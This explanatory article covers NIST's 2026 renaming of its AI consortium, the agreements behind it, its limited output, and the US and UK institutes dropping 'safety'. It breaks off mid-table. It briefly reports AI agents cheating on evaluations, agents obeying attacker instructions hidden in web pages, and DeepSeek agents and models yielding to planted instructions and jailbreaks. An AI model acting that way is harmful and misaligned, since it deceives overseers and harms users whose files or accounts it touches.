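# The renaming of NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium

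## NIST and how its research consortia work

On 29 May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The consortium is a group of more than 280 outside organizations that do joint research on artificial intelligence with NIST. MeriTalk lists state and local governments, nonprofits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among its members. NIST said it changed the name because the group's goals had broadened, and that the consortium would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption and seek new members. The change drew attention mainly because it dropped the word "safety". The Trump administration had removed the same word from the name of a sister body, the US AI Safety Institute, a year earlier, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges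 with new name, scope and call for members* treated the second renaming as a continuation of the first. The announcement was also the first news of the consortium in some time. NIST had published no record of its meetings, goals or results, so outsiders could hardly tell what it had done since its launch in 2024.

### An agency that measures and does not regulate

NIST dates from 1901. It keeps the official US time with atomic clocks, and The National (2026) notes that it is widely credited for American standards in data encryption, mobile phones and the internet. Much of its other work is more routine, such as calibrating instruments and selling reference materials of known composition, which other laboratories use to check their equipment. Its AI workload has grown. The AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy plan of July 2025, names NIST in more than 25 of its roughly 90 recommended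 actions, according to a briefing that NIST (2026) gave its outside advisers in March. One of those actions was to convene the consortium.

NIST cannot fine an AI company or keep a model off the market, and private firms are free to ignore its guidelines. Private bodies run by committees of companies and experts write most technical standards in the United States. NIST contributes research, staff time and sometimes a first draft, but it usually does not have the final say.

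A voluntary NIST document can gain legal force when an agency writes it into contracts or a legislature refers to it in a law. NIST Special Publication 800-171, for example, lists security requirements for organizations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. A standard Pentagon contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors who handle such information to implement the list and to pass the duty on to subcontractors who also handle it. A machine shop that has never dealt with NIST can therefore have to comply with the list to satisfy its customer's contract, and can lose business if it falls short. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company whose security program conforms to the same publication a defense in court if it is sued over a data breach. NIST has no enforcement role in either case. A guideline on testing AI could gain legal force in the same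 ways, which is a reason to care who helps write it.

### Measurement science

Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure something validly and repeatably. Physicists settled the basic questions for length and mass long ago, but those questions are still open for chatbots.

Two laboratories measure how often the same customer-service chatbot answers incorrectly. Both draw questions at random from one large pool. Laboratory A asks 200 questions with no further instructions and uses a computer program that marks an answer wrong unless it exactly matches the answer key. The program counts 30 errors, or 15%. Laboratory B asks 1,000 questions, tells the chatbot to check each answer before replying, and has people mark the answers. They count 80 errors, or 8%. The company's specification allows an error rate of at most 10%, so the chatbot fails Laboratory A's test but passes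 Laboratory B's.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference between A's and B's error rates, even though sampling a limited number of questions can move a score. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of questions. This gives 4.9 percentage points for A and 1.7 for B, so their ranges, 10.1–19.9% and 6.3–9.7%, do not overlap.

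Next, A gives its 30 failures to B's human graders, who find that 8 were correct answers in different words ("two weeks" where the answer key had "14 days"). That leaves 22 errors, or 11%. A then asks its 200 questions again with B's prompt and B's graders, and gets 18 errors, or 9%. The grading accounts for four points of the original seven-point gap, and the prompt for two. The remaining point is well within the margin of error for a test of 200 questions. Both laboratories calculated their results correctly, but they had never agreed on how to ask a question or what counts as an error.

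That agreement would make the result repeatable, but making it valid is harder. The pool might consist mostly of questions about opening hours, while real customers mostly ask about refunds. Both laboratories could then report 8% every time, and the company would still not know how its chatbot treats customers.

NIST calls these checks testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing means running the system and recording what it does, and evaluation means judging the results. Verification means checking whether the system meets its design requirements, here the 10% ceiling. Validation means checking whether it suits its intended use. A chatbot that does well only on questions about opening hours could pass verification and fail validation.

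Real evaluations have the same problems. On a 600-question test, the formula above gives a model that answers half the questions correctly a margin of error of about four points either way, so a lead of two or three points over a rival may mean nothing. DualChem, a test of how AI models handle chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, has 600 questions. Scale AI developed it with government evaluators and published it in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models generally got about 50% right and the best got about 67%, a gap far too wide to be due to chance. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn widely distributed tests, and a good score may then reflect familiarity with the questions. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that Kelley described in July in *NIST unveils new AI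 evaluation platform* (2026), also grades models on exclusive data. Keeping the data private does not solve every problem, though. NIST researchers have also published work on AI agents that try to cheat on standardized evaluations, and if an agent succeeds, its high score does not reflect the skill being tested.

### The agreement behind a consortium

NIST routinely sets up consortia. Its list includes groups on ceramic powders, polymer blends and the flammability of nanocomposites. Two days before the AI notice of May 2026, the Federal Register (2026) published a notice for another new NIST consortium, which would also accept letters of interest (organizations' applications to join) on an ongoing basis.

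Members of the AI consortium sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, or CRADA. Its legal basis is section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, which Congress added in 1986 to help federal laboratories work with industry. According to GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, an agency may let the director of a federal laboratory make such agreements with companies, universities, foundations, other nonprofits, state and local governments, or other federal agencies. The agreement must cover specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. If the agency's head wants a chance to object, the agreement must allow 30 days for that.

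The two sides then pool resources. Both may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property. The partner may also contribute money, but the statute bars the government from giving federal funds to a non-federal partner. Under the statute, a CRADA is not a procurement contract, so NIST does not need to pick the lowest bidder. NIST's guidance for partners explains that the work can take place at NIST, at the partner's laboratory or at both.

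The ban on payments makes it harder for small organizations to take part, because every member covers its own costs. A large AI developer can spare three engineers more easily than a small nonprofit can spare one. The statute does a little to counter this by requiring laboratory directors to give special consideration to small businesses and to consortia that include them. It also requires directors to prefer business units in the United States that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there.

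Rights to an invention depend on whose employee made it. If a member's employee alone invents a better program for grading chatbot answers, the member may keep the patent, but the government normally gets a free, permanent, non-exclusive license to use the invention for research and other government purposes. If a NIST employee invents the program, alone or jointly, NIST must ensure that the partner has the option of an exclusive license for a field of use agreed in advance, such as medical chatbots. If there are several partners, the law requires an offer of rights that together equal those of a single exclusive licensee. The government keeps its own license in these cases too. In exceptional cases, it can require the holder of an exclusive license to share it, for example to meet health or safety needs that the holder is not reasonably meeting.

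For a group whose main products are test methods and draft standards, the rules on information probably matter more than those on patents. NIST must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that a member brings in, such as unpublished test results for its own model, and the statute sets no end date for this duty. If the joint research produces information that would have been a trade secret had it come from a member, the laboratory director may choose to withhold it for up to five years, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Since 2021 an agency has been able to authorize up to 30 years for technology that needs that long to reach the market, and the law gives nuclear technology as an example. Nothing in the section obviously required NIST to publish as little about the consortium's first two years as it did.

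One reason to use a single standard agreement for hundreds of organizations is that it requires far fewer contracts. If 280 organizations each had to settle terms with every other, they would need 280 × 279 ÷ 2 = 39,060 agreements. If each signs the standard text with NIST instead, they need 280. Lawyers answer the same questions about patents and secrecy once, and a company can join knowing that its competitor signed the same basic terms. The statute makes a similar case for model agreements, on the grounds that they standardize practice, resolve common legal issues and make review quick, but that passage concerns laboratories run by contractors, which NIST's are not. A common text also lets the agency change direction without starting again. When NIST rewrote the consortium's scope in 2026, it sent existing members an amendment to sign and did not ask them to reapply.

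A CRADA can also be between just two parties. DualChem came out of one that Scale AI and the government's AI testers announced in February 2025. According to Scale's head of policy, the company asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Two parties can agree on a single product and finish it. The consortium's agreement has to suit members as different as a software giant and a state government, so its terms are bound to be more general.

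### The consortium, the center and the laboratory

Press reports often confuse three bodies that work on AI at or with NIST. The consortium is the one whose members come from outside the agency. It is best thought of as a set of signed agreements, plus the working groups that the signatories join, rather than as a unit of NIST. Locascio (2024), then NIST's director, described the agency's structure in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* and listed the consortium under public-private partnerships, next to a manufacturing institute and apart from the agency's own AI programs.

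The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) consists of government staff who test AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its evaluators measure how well models reason and write software, and whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. They also assess Chinese models and try to hijack AI agents in an imitation of Google's office software, which they built and filled with thousands of realistic files. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the center's budget at $10 million a year and found that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

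CAISI gets early access to models through memoranda of understanding with AI developers, which let its staff examine a model before release and try to break its safeguards without violating the terms of service. Consortium membership is separate, so OpenAI's presence on the members' list does not by itself mean that anyone at NIST has tested an OpenAI model. The two arrangements are easy to confuse because the March 2026 briefing lists the consortium's CRADA among CAISI's partnerships, as a source of private benchmarks and proprietary data.

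The Information Technology Laboratory is much older than CAISI, and AI is only part of its work. It does research on measurement and helps prepare standards. CAISI might test whether a model can help a novice make a toxin, while the laboratory is more likely to study how to design such a test soundly and how another team could repeat it. One of the laboratory's programs, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), gives organizations resources for evaluating the effects of their own systems. The consortium draws on the work of both bodies. One of its six task groups is to develop tools for ARIA, and another deals with chemical and biological security, a field in which CAISI runs its own tests.

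## The AI Safety Institute Consortium from 2023 to 2025

The consortium began as a way to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 to assign AI work across the government, much of it on short deadlines. Three days later NIST (2023) listed its main assignments: a companion for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework, guidance on authenticating human-made content and watermarking AI-made content, guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, and environments for testing AI systems. The framework, which NIST had published that January, is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of an AI system. NIST said it would rely heavily on industry and other outsiders, and it invited organizations to join a new consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute, which the government had announced the day before at a summit in Britain.

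NIST created the consortium because of the order, but its legal authority to do so came from statute. In the founding notice (88 FR 75276), published in the Federal Register on 2 November 2023, NIST cited three provisions of title 15 of the US Code: the section on CRADAs, a section on AI standards from the National AI Initiative Act, and NIST's general powers. When President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the consortium lost the list of assignments it had been set up to help with, but its agreements with members did not depend on that list. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, some of the original agreements were still active in July 2026.

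### The founding notice

The notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), gives the purpose as "a new measurement science" for AI. The consortium was to find effective, scalable techniques and metrics that different organizations could use together to promote safe and trustworthy AI. NIST emphasized the most advanced systems, especially the most capable foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. It also wanted to keep the public safe and align AI with society's values. Reducing market uncertainty and encouraging innovation were aims from the start too, though less prominent ones.

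NIST then set the consortium nine tasks:

1. Produce guidelines, tools and best practices that could feed into industry standards for safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
2. Produce guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, above all those that could cause harm.
3. Find ways to build security into the development of generative AI, with special attention to "dual-use" foundation models.
4. Develop testing environments and make sure people can use them.
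5. Produce guidance on red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and on machine learning that protects private data.
6. Produce guidance and tools for authenticating digital content, for instance to show whether a photograph is genuine.
7. Set out the skills that AI workers need, including TEVV.
8. Study how people make sense of AI and use it in different settings.
9. Explain how the many parties involved in an AI system, from its first developer to its users, depend on one another.

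The second and third tasks are closest to what most people in the field mean by AI safety. Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The last three tasks are about people and organizations, and a consortium could succeed at them without working on frontier models.

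Nearly all of the nine tasks call for guidance of some kind. NIST set no deadlines, priorities or criteria for completion, so it is hard to say whether the consortium succeeded. For example, "Develop and ensure the availability of testing environments" could mean building a shared computing facility or publishing a web page with links.

Any organization that could contribute expertise, data, models or products could apply, and NIST would select from complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST listed 17 fields of useful expertise, including red-teaming, fairness, psychometrics and economic analysis. Members could also offer infrastructure or space for visiting researchers.

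The notice said that the consortium's work "will be open and transparent", a statement that has since caused NIST some embarrassment. The agency qualified it within about two weeks. At a workshop for prospective members on 17 November, Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI advisor, and Jake Taylor, a senior advisor, presented slides titled *A USAISI Workshop*. The slides gave as one reason for having a consortium an approach that was, "where possible", open and transparent. Tabassi and Taylor also wanted a shared space for "complex conversations", and a company is more likely to discuss its model's failures if its competitors' customers are not listening. These two aims conflict, and NIST did not settle in either the notice or the slides which would take priority.

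They modeled the new group on NIST consortia in biotechnology. One of these, Genome in a Bottle, characterizes benchmark human genomes, which laboratories can use to check their own sequencing. Outsiders can judge that consortium by its reference genomes without seeing its meeting minutes, but they have much less evidence for judging a group that mostly discusses guidance.

### The launch and the working groups

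Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium's 200-plus members on 8 February 2024, a day after naming Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* listed Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Cohere and Anthropic, along with research laboratories and civil society groups. In a statement that MeriTalk carried, Raimondo said the consortium's goals were to "set safety standards and protect our innovation ecosystem". NIST called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams to date. That may well have been true, but it describes who had signed up, and the members had barely started work. By June the consortium had more than 280 members, according to *AI Innovation Lab*, the slides that Tabassi (2024) showed to NIST's outside advisers.

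The workshop in November 2023 had proposed four working groups. The first would deal with the risks and capabilities of generative AI. The second would look at how to authenticate, detect and label synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that an algorithm has generated or significantly altered. The third, on evaluating capabilities, would cover red-teaming, tests before a model's release and monitoring afterwards. The fourth, "Society and Technology", would work on standards and on putting the Risk Management Framework into practice.

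After the launch there were five:

- Risk Management for Generative AI
- Synthetic Content
- Capability Evaluations
- Red-Teaming
- Safety and Security

Red-teaming had become its own group, and the Society and Technology group no longer existed. As a result, the last three of the nine founding tasks, on workforce skills, human behavior and the links between developers and users, no longer clearly belonged to any group. The five groups correspond closely to the priorities from Biden's order that NIST (2024) listed when it announced the launch, and Tabassi said their job was to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order. The order's assignments therefore seem to have shaped the organization more than the notice's longer list did.

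NIST does not appear to have published a list of what each group was to deliver. The order's assignments and the workshop slides suggest that the risk management group would help with the companion to the framework, and the synthetic content group with guidance on authentication and watermarking. They also suggest that Capability Evaluations would work on benchmarks, Red-Teaming on guidelines for attacking models, and Safety and Security on secure development practices. The groups may have divided the work differently in practice.

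Members' own accounts add little. White, Malaika and colleagues reported for LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI, that people from its community had joined all five groups to contribute to discussions and "planned deliverables", but they did not list the deliverables. They also called the second group "Synthetic Data", a term that usually refers to artificial data for training or testing models rather than to deepfakes and watermarks.

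The consortium later added at least one narrower group, the Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which NIST said it was "restarting" when it announced the renaming in May 2026. This is the only early task group that NIST has clearly identified by name. Its starting date, members and relation to the five working groups are not public.

### What the consortium produced

Members first met in person on 7 December 2024 at the University of Maryland, ten months after the launch. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024) reported more than 290 members and described three pieces of work that members presented at the meeting.

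One was a voluntary reporting template, a form for organizations to share how they manage the risks of generative AI. Another dealt with testing whether foundation models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, including capability assessment (what a model can do), threat modeling (who might use it, and how), and evaluation methods. The third concerned safeguards for models that a developer runs as a service, which customers can send requests to but not copy. Members assessed why it is hard to stop deliberate misuse of such models and what to try next. NIST's account gives the subject of each presentation but none of the findings, and it mentions "key takeaways" on threat modeling without stating them.

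In January 2025 about 140 experts met at a workshop held under the consortium's name to discuss how AI agents use tools. An agent is an AI model inside software that lets the model act as well as write text, for example by searching the web, running code or filling in a form. At the time, nobody had tried to classify these tools comprehensively, according to NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published on 5 August 2025. Without shared terms, a developer who says that an agent "can use the web" may mean either that it reads search results or that it can log in and buy things.

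Participants came up with seven ways to sort tools. A tool that lets an agent send email shows how they differ:

- By function, the tool sends messages.
- By access, it reaches outside the organization and can change things there.
- By risk, it takes actions that the agent cannot reverse.
- By reliability, the question is how consistently a given model uses it correctly, and whether the mail program itself works.
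- By modality, the agent might operate it through typed commands or by clicking on a screen.
- By monitoring, it is fairly easy to oversee, because mail servers keep logs.
- By autonomy, it matters whether the agent may send a message without asking first.

The participants did not choose one. Some suggested combining several because, for instance, the risk of sending email depends partly on who can see the log and who must approve the message.

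NIST worked out two of the approaches in detail. The first sorts tools by purpose into perception, reasoning and action, and then into 11 types. Perception has one type, sensors, which includes internet search and internal databases. The three reasoning types are planning, analysis and the management of resources such as memory. The other seven types cover actions such as logging in, running code, moving a robotic arm, making phone calls and directing other agents.

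The second classification asks two questions: whether the agent works with trusted material, and how much it can change. NIST gave an example for each combination:

| | Read only | Limited changes | Broad changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Looking up documents in a fixed collection before answering | Operating one particular application | Writing code in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | Researching a question on the open web | Using a web browser | Operating a whole computer |

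The danger grows toward the bottom right of the table. An agent that researches a question on the open web may find a page where an attacker has hidden instructions. If the agent can only read, the likely damage is a bad report, but if it controls a whole computer, it might follow the instructions and delete files or send them to someone. A company could use the table to decide which agents need a human to approve their actions, and reduce the risk by moving an agent up or to the left.

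The classifications are modestly useful because they give people a vocabulary. A measurement scientist would next want to know whether two engineers would classify the same agent in the same way, but nobody at the workshop seems to have tested this. The engineers might well disagree, because in the first classification internet search is a sensor but interacting with a website is computer use, so a browser belongs to both categories. NIST presented the lists as a starting point and asked for comments.

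It also credited the consortium with helping to shape the lessons, which makes them the clearest example of a public result from the group's first two years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the lessons and lists the consortium and CAISI as their authors. One citation is weak evidence of influence, but it is more than there is for the three presentations from the plenary.

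### Documents that NIST and the institute wrote

NIST published longer and better-known documents on the same subjects during these years, and it generally credited other people for them.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled as a profile for generative AI, came out in July 2024 as the companion to the Risk Management Framework. It describes 12 risks, from confident false statements to help with weapons, and suggests actions against them. In the acknowledgments, NIST thanks the wider community, eight named staff members and guest researchers, and its Generative AI Public Working Group, which began in June 2023, before Biden's order, and worked through an open online workspace. The consortium appears only in a standard paragraph about NIST's AI activities. Timing probably explains much of its absence elsewhere, since the draft was already out for public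 comment in April 2024, less than three months after the consortium's launch, along with drafts on secure software, synthetic content and international standards.

The final report on synthetic content, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024), followed in November 2024 and surveyed technical ways of making the origin of digital content clear. It lists six individuals as authors, and Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* attributes its release to the safety institute. The consortium had a working group on the same subject.

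The guidelines on misuse are the most plausible case of an uncredited contribution by the consortium. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, names only the institute on its title page. It sets seven objectives, such as identifying how people might misuse a model, measuring the risk before release and monitoring for misuse afterwards. Unlike the first draft of July 2024, it has a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The institute released it on 15 January 2025, less than six weeks after consortium members had presented their own work on evaluating chemical and biological misuse. The two may well be connected, but NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits the improvements to comments from more than 70 outside experts and does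 not mention the consortium. Some of those experts may have worked for member organizations, but they could have sent the same comments even if their organizations had not joined.

The pattern continued after the institute became CAISI. In January 2026 it released draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. This work is close to the second of the consortium's founding tasks. Yet NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* traces the draft to CAISI's experience of testing models with leading American AI organizations and to measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. It does not mention the consortium, which was then two years old and included several of the leading AI companies.

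NIST's leadership described the division of labor similarly. In October 2024 Locascio credited the safety institute and NIST's AI Innovation Lab with five products that the agency had delivered under Biden's order: the misuse guidelines, the generative AI profile, a document on protecting training data, a plan for international work on standards, and Dioptra, open-source software for testing how AI models respond to attacks.

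The consortium may still have contributed to these documents, since working groups can change a text by talking to its writers, and acknowledgments seldom record conversations. But the only work from before 2026 that NIST has publicly credited to the consortium is the lessons on tool use and three presentations, which is little for a group with more than 280 members.

### Was the work secret?

NIST had published some records of the consortium's goals, meetings and accomplishments before May 2026, so FedScoop's complaint that month that it had shared none was wrong if taken literally. The goals had been in the Federal Register since November 2023. NIST reported on the plenary within a week, giving the date, the place and the subjects of the presentations. The lessons on tool use, which are an accomplishment, have been on NIST's website since August 2025. NIST also announced the consortium's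 members in February 2024 and has a public list of them, which includes Adobe, Anthropic, Boeing and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids.

FedScoop was right about the larger point, though. The working groups' minutes, membership and schedules do not appear to be public, nor do the texts that members presented in Maryland. Outsiders cannot tell how often the Red-Teaming group met or whether it finished anything. Confidentiality explains some of this, since members may have shared test results that NIST must protect, but it does not explain the lack of a simple list of projects. The Generative AI Public Working Group, which had no confidentiality agreements to honor, disclosed more about its work. The July 2024 profile names the four topics the group covered and explains how they shaped the result.

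There are also fewer public records of the consortium after January 2025. At the end of 2024, NIST said that the consortium was closed to new members and that it expected to open a new application process in 2025. It opened one in May 2026. The lessons published in August 2025 came from a workshop held that January, and there seems to be no public record of a later meeting under the old name. In July 2026, NIST wrote that it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" the following month. This suggests that they had slowed or stopped, but NIST did not say when or why.

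## The American and British institutes that dropped “safety” in 2025

By December 2026 the consortium had used its new name for only six months, too short a time to tell how the change affected its work. Two government institutes that dropped the word "safety" in 2025 have used their new names for longer. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute, to which NIST had attached the consortium, became CAISI that June.

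### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the change on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that businesses will only use AI if they can trust it, and that criminals were already misusing it. In one case, attackers used live deepfakes to imitate bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million. Kyle also wanted the name to match what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff were scientists, not politicians, and that it was not up to them to decide what counts as bias or discrimination.

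This last argument has some merit, but it doesn't apply to all bias. A laboratory can test whether a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent, and people of any party can accept the result. Whether a model's answers about immigration are biased depends partly on political values, and scientists who ruled on that would be making policy. But a tester can also give a model two identical job applications under different names and count how often it prefers one of them, which takes no more political judgment than many security tests do.

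The UK government's press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's laboratory on the dual-use scientific abilities of frontier models. Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not they were openly released, and said that Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

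Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. These claims are only partly convincing, because when the government set up the institute in November 2023, it listed societal impacts as one of four areas for testing, alongside dual-use capabilities, the security of AI systems and loss of control.

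Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies how AI affects society, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. The government had earlier promised to deal with a range of harms through the institute, and Birtwistle said it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of the department were handling bias through a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance. The government was therefore still addressing bias, but the grant competition does not have the institute's early access to the most capable models.

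Kyle kept loss of control, the part of "safety" that worries many AI researchers most, among the institute's concerns. In the speech, he said that its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The letter to Onwurah repeats the warning that some risks may come from the models themselves. The press release does not mention loss of control, so someone who read only that could conclude that the institute now dealt only with criminals and hostile states.

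The AI Security Institute funds outside research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. The institute says that its grant funding totals more than £15 million, and that it also tests leading systems before their release and advises governments on new capabilities and risks. The alignment funding suggests that the institute's concerns extend beyond fraud and terrorism.

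The institute's parent department is less certain. The institute's own site lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the government's page for the AI Security Institute lists it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. One of the two is presumably out of date.

### The American institute before its renaming

The American institute came closer to disappearing. After revoking Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, President Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, on 23 January 2025. The new order made sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI US policy, and called for AI systems free of ideological bias. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Trump also asked for a plan within 180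 days, which became the AI Action Plan.

The new order did not mention the safety institute. But the revoked order had assigned much of the institute's work, including its guidelines on misuse, so the review covered that work. For the next four months the institute had no clear mandate.

The institute was also losing people. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. Locascio had already left NIST to run the American National Standards Institute, the private body that coordinates US standards. Later in February, the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, recent hires who are easier to fire than other government staff. The institute was only about a year old, so most of its staff were probably still on probation. Fortune (2025) quoted Jason Green-Lowe, head of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, accusing the government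 of "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe". The Department of Energy and the National Security Agency also worked on the dangers of AI, so "only" was an exaggeration. The institute survived, but it is unclear how many of its staff lost their jobs.

### Lutnick's argument and its critics

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that for far too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national ...". That wording is a little odd, because CAISI was to keep testing models for national security risks. He was presumably criticizing the broader agenda that the Biden administration had called safety.

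Lutnick gave no examples, but one can make a serious argument for the accusation. "Safety" has no agreed limits. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI covers help with weapons, but also harmful bias and threats to the integrity of information. Once a government agency has listed misinformation as a risk, a developer who wants to look responsible has a reason to train its model to refuse or hedge on disputed political questions, even without an order. The guidance is voluntary, but a contract or a state law can adopt it later. Meanwhile, the developer is giving the same agency early access to its models and wants to stay on good terms with it.

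Censorship of this kind would in one way be worse than open regulation. An agency that issues a rule must usually publish a draft and take comments, and a company can challenge the rule in court. If a developer adjusts its model to please an agency, there is no rule to challenge, and users never find out why the chatbot will not answer. Small companies may also struggle to afford the staff that large ones hire to follow the guidance. The remedy, on this view, is to limit government testers to demonstrable dangers that people of all parties recognize. The Commerce Department similarly told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Kyle had made a similar distinction in Munich.

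The argument works better against NIST's risk framework than against the institute. The institute's guidelines on misuse dealt mainly with threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, and it had no power to regulate anyone. If the framework's language about misinformation was the problem, NIST could edit the framework, and the government later told it to do so in the AI Action Plan. The government also still judges what models say about politics. CAISI now measures how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It is reasonable to want to know this, but the practice is hard to defend if one thinks government scientists should not grade political speech at all.

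Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the new name reflected a deeper shift in national priorities, from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public toward innovation, speed and global competition. CAISI's list of tasks partly supports this view. Three of the six would have suited the old institute: helping to write guidelines and voluntary standards, testing models under voluntary agreements with developers, and coordinating with other agencies. The other three were to compare American AI with that of adversaries, to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad while ensuring that the United States dominates international standards.

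CAISI therefore has to promote the companies whose models it tests, so it may be slow to announce bad news about an American product. The word "demonstrable" is also a problem, because an AI system's escape from its developers' control would be hard to demonstrate before it happened, which is the sensible time to study it. The Commerce Department did not name this risk, though Kyle did.

Others thought that little had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carson's group lobbies for AI safeguards, so its approval carries some weight. But it also wanted Congress to fund the center,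 and had little to gain from saying the center existed in name only.

Lutnick described the center differently to different audiences. At a gala that evening, he said people would go to CAISI voluntarily for analysis and standards. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the host's report of the event, describes Trump as "closing" the old institute, whereas the Commerce Department wrote of reforming it. Lutnick still explained the center's purpose in terms of safety after removing the word from its name. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and that the government would not regulate.

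### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known publications compare Chinese models with American ones. For the first, in September 2025, its staff ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, in a simulated environment, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware. With a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

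Lutnick said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That was fair for security, and for software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but the gap was small in general knowledge. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025). Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. CAISI also found that Kimi agreed with the Communist Party's talking points at a rate of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English.

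The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI published in May 2026, is more interesting as measurement. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. The scores below, from the same evaluation, help explain the disagreement:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
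|---|---|---|---|
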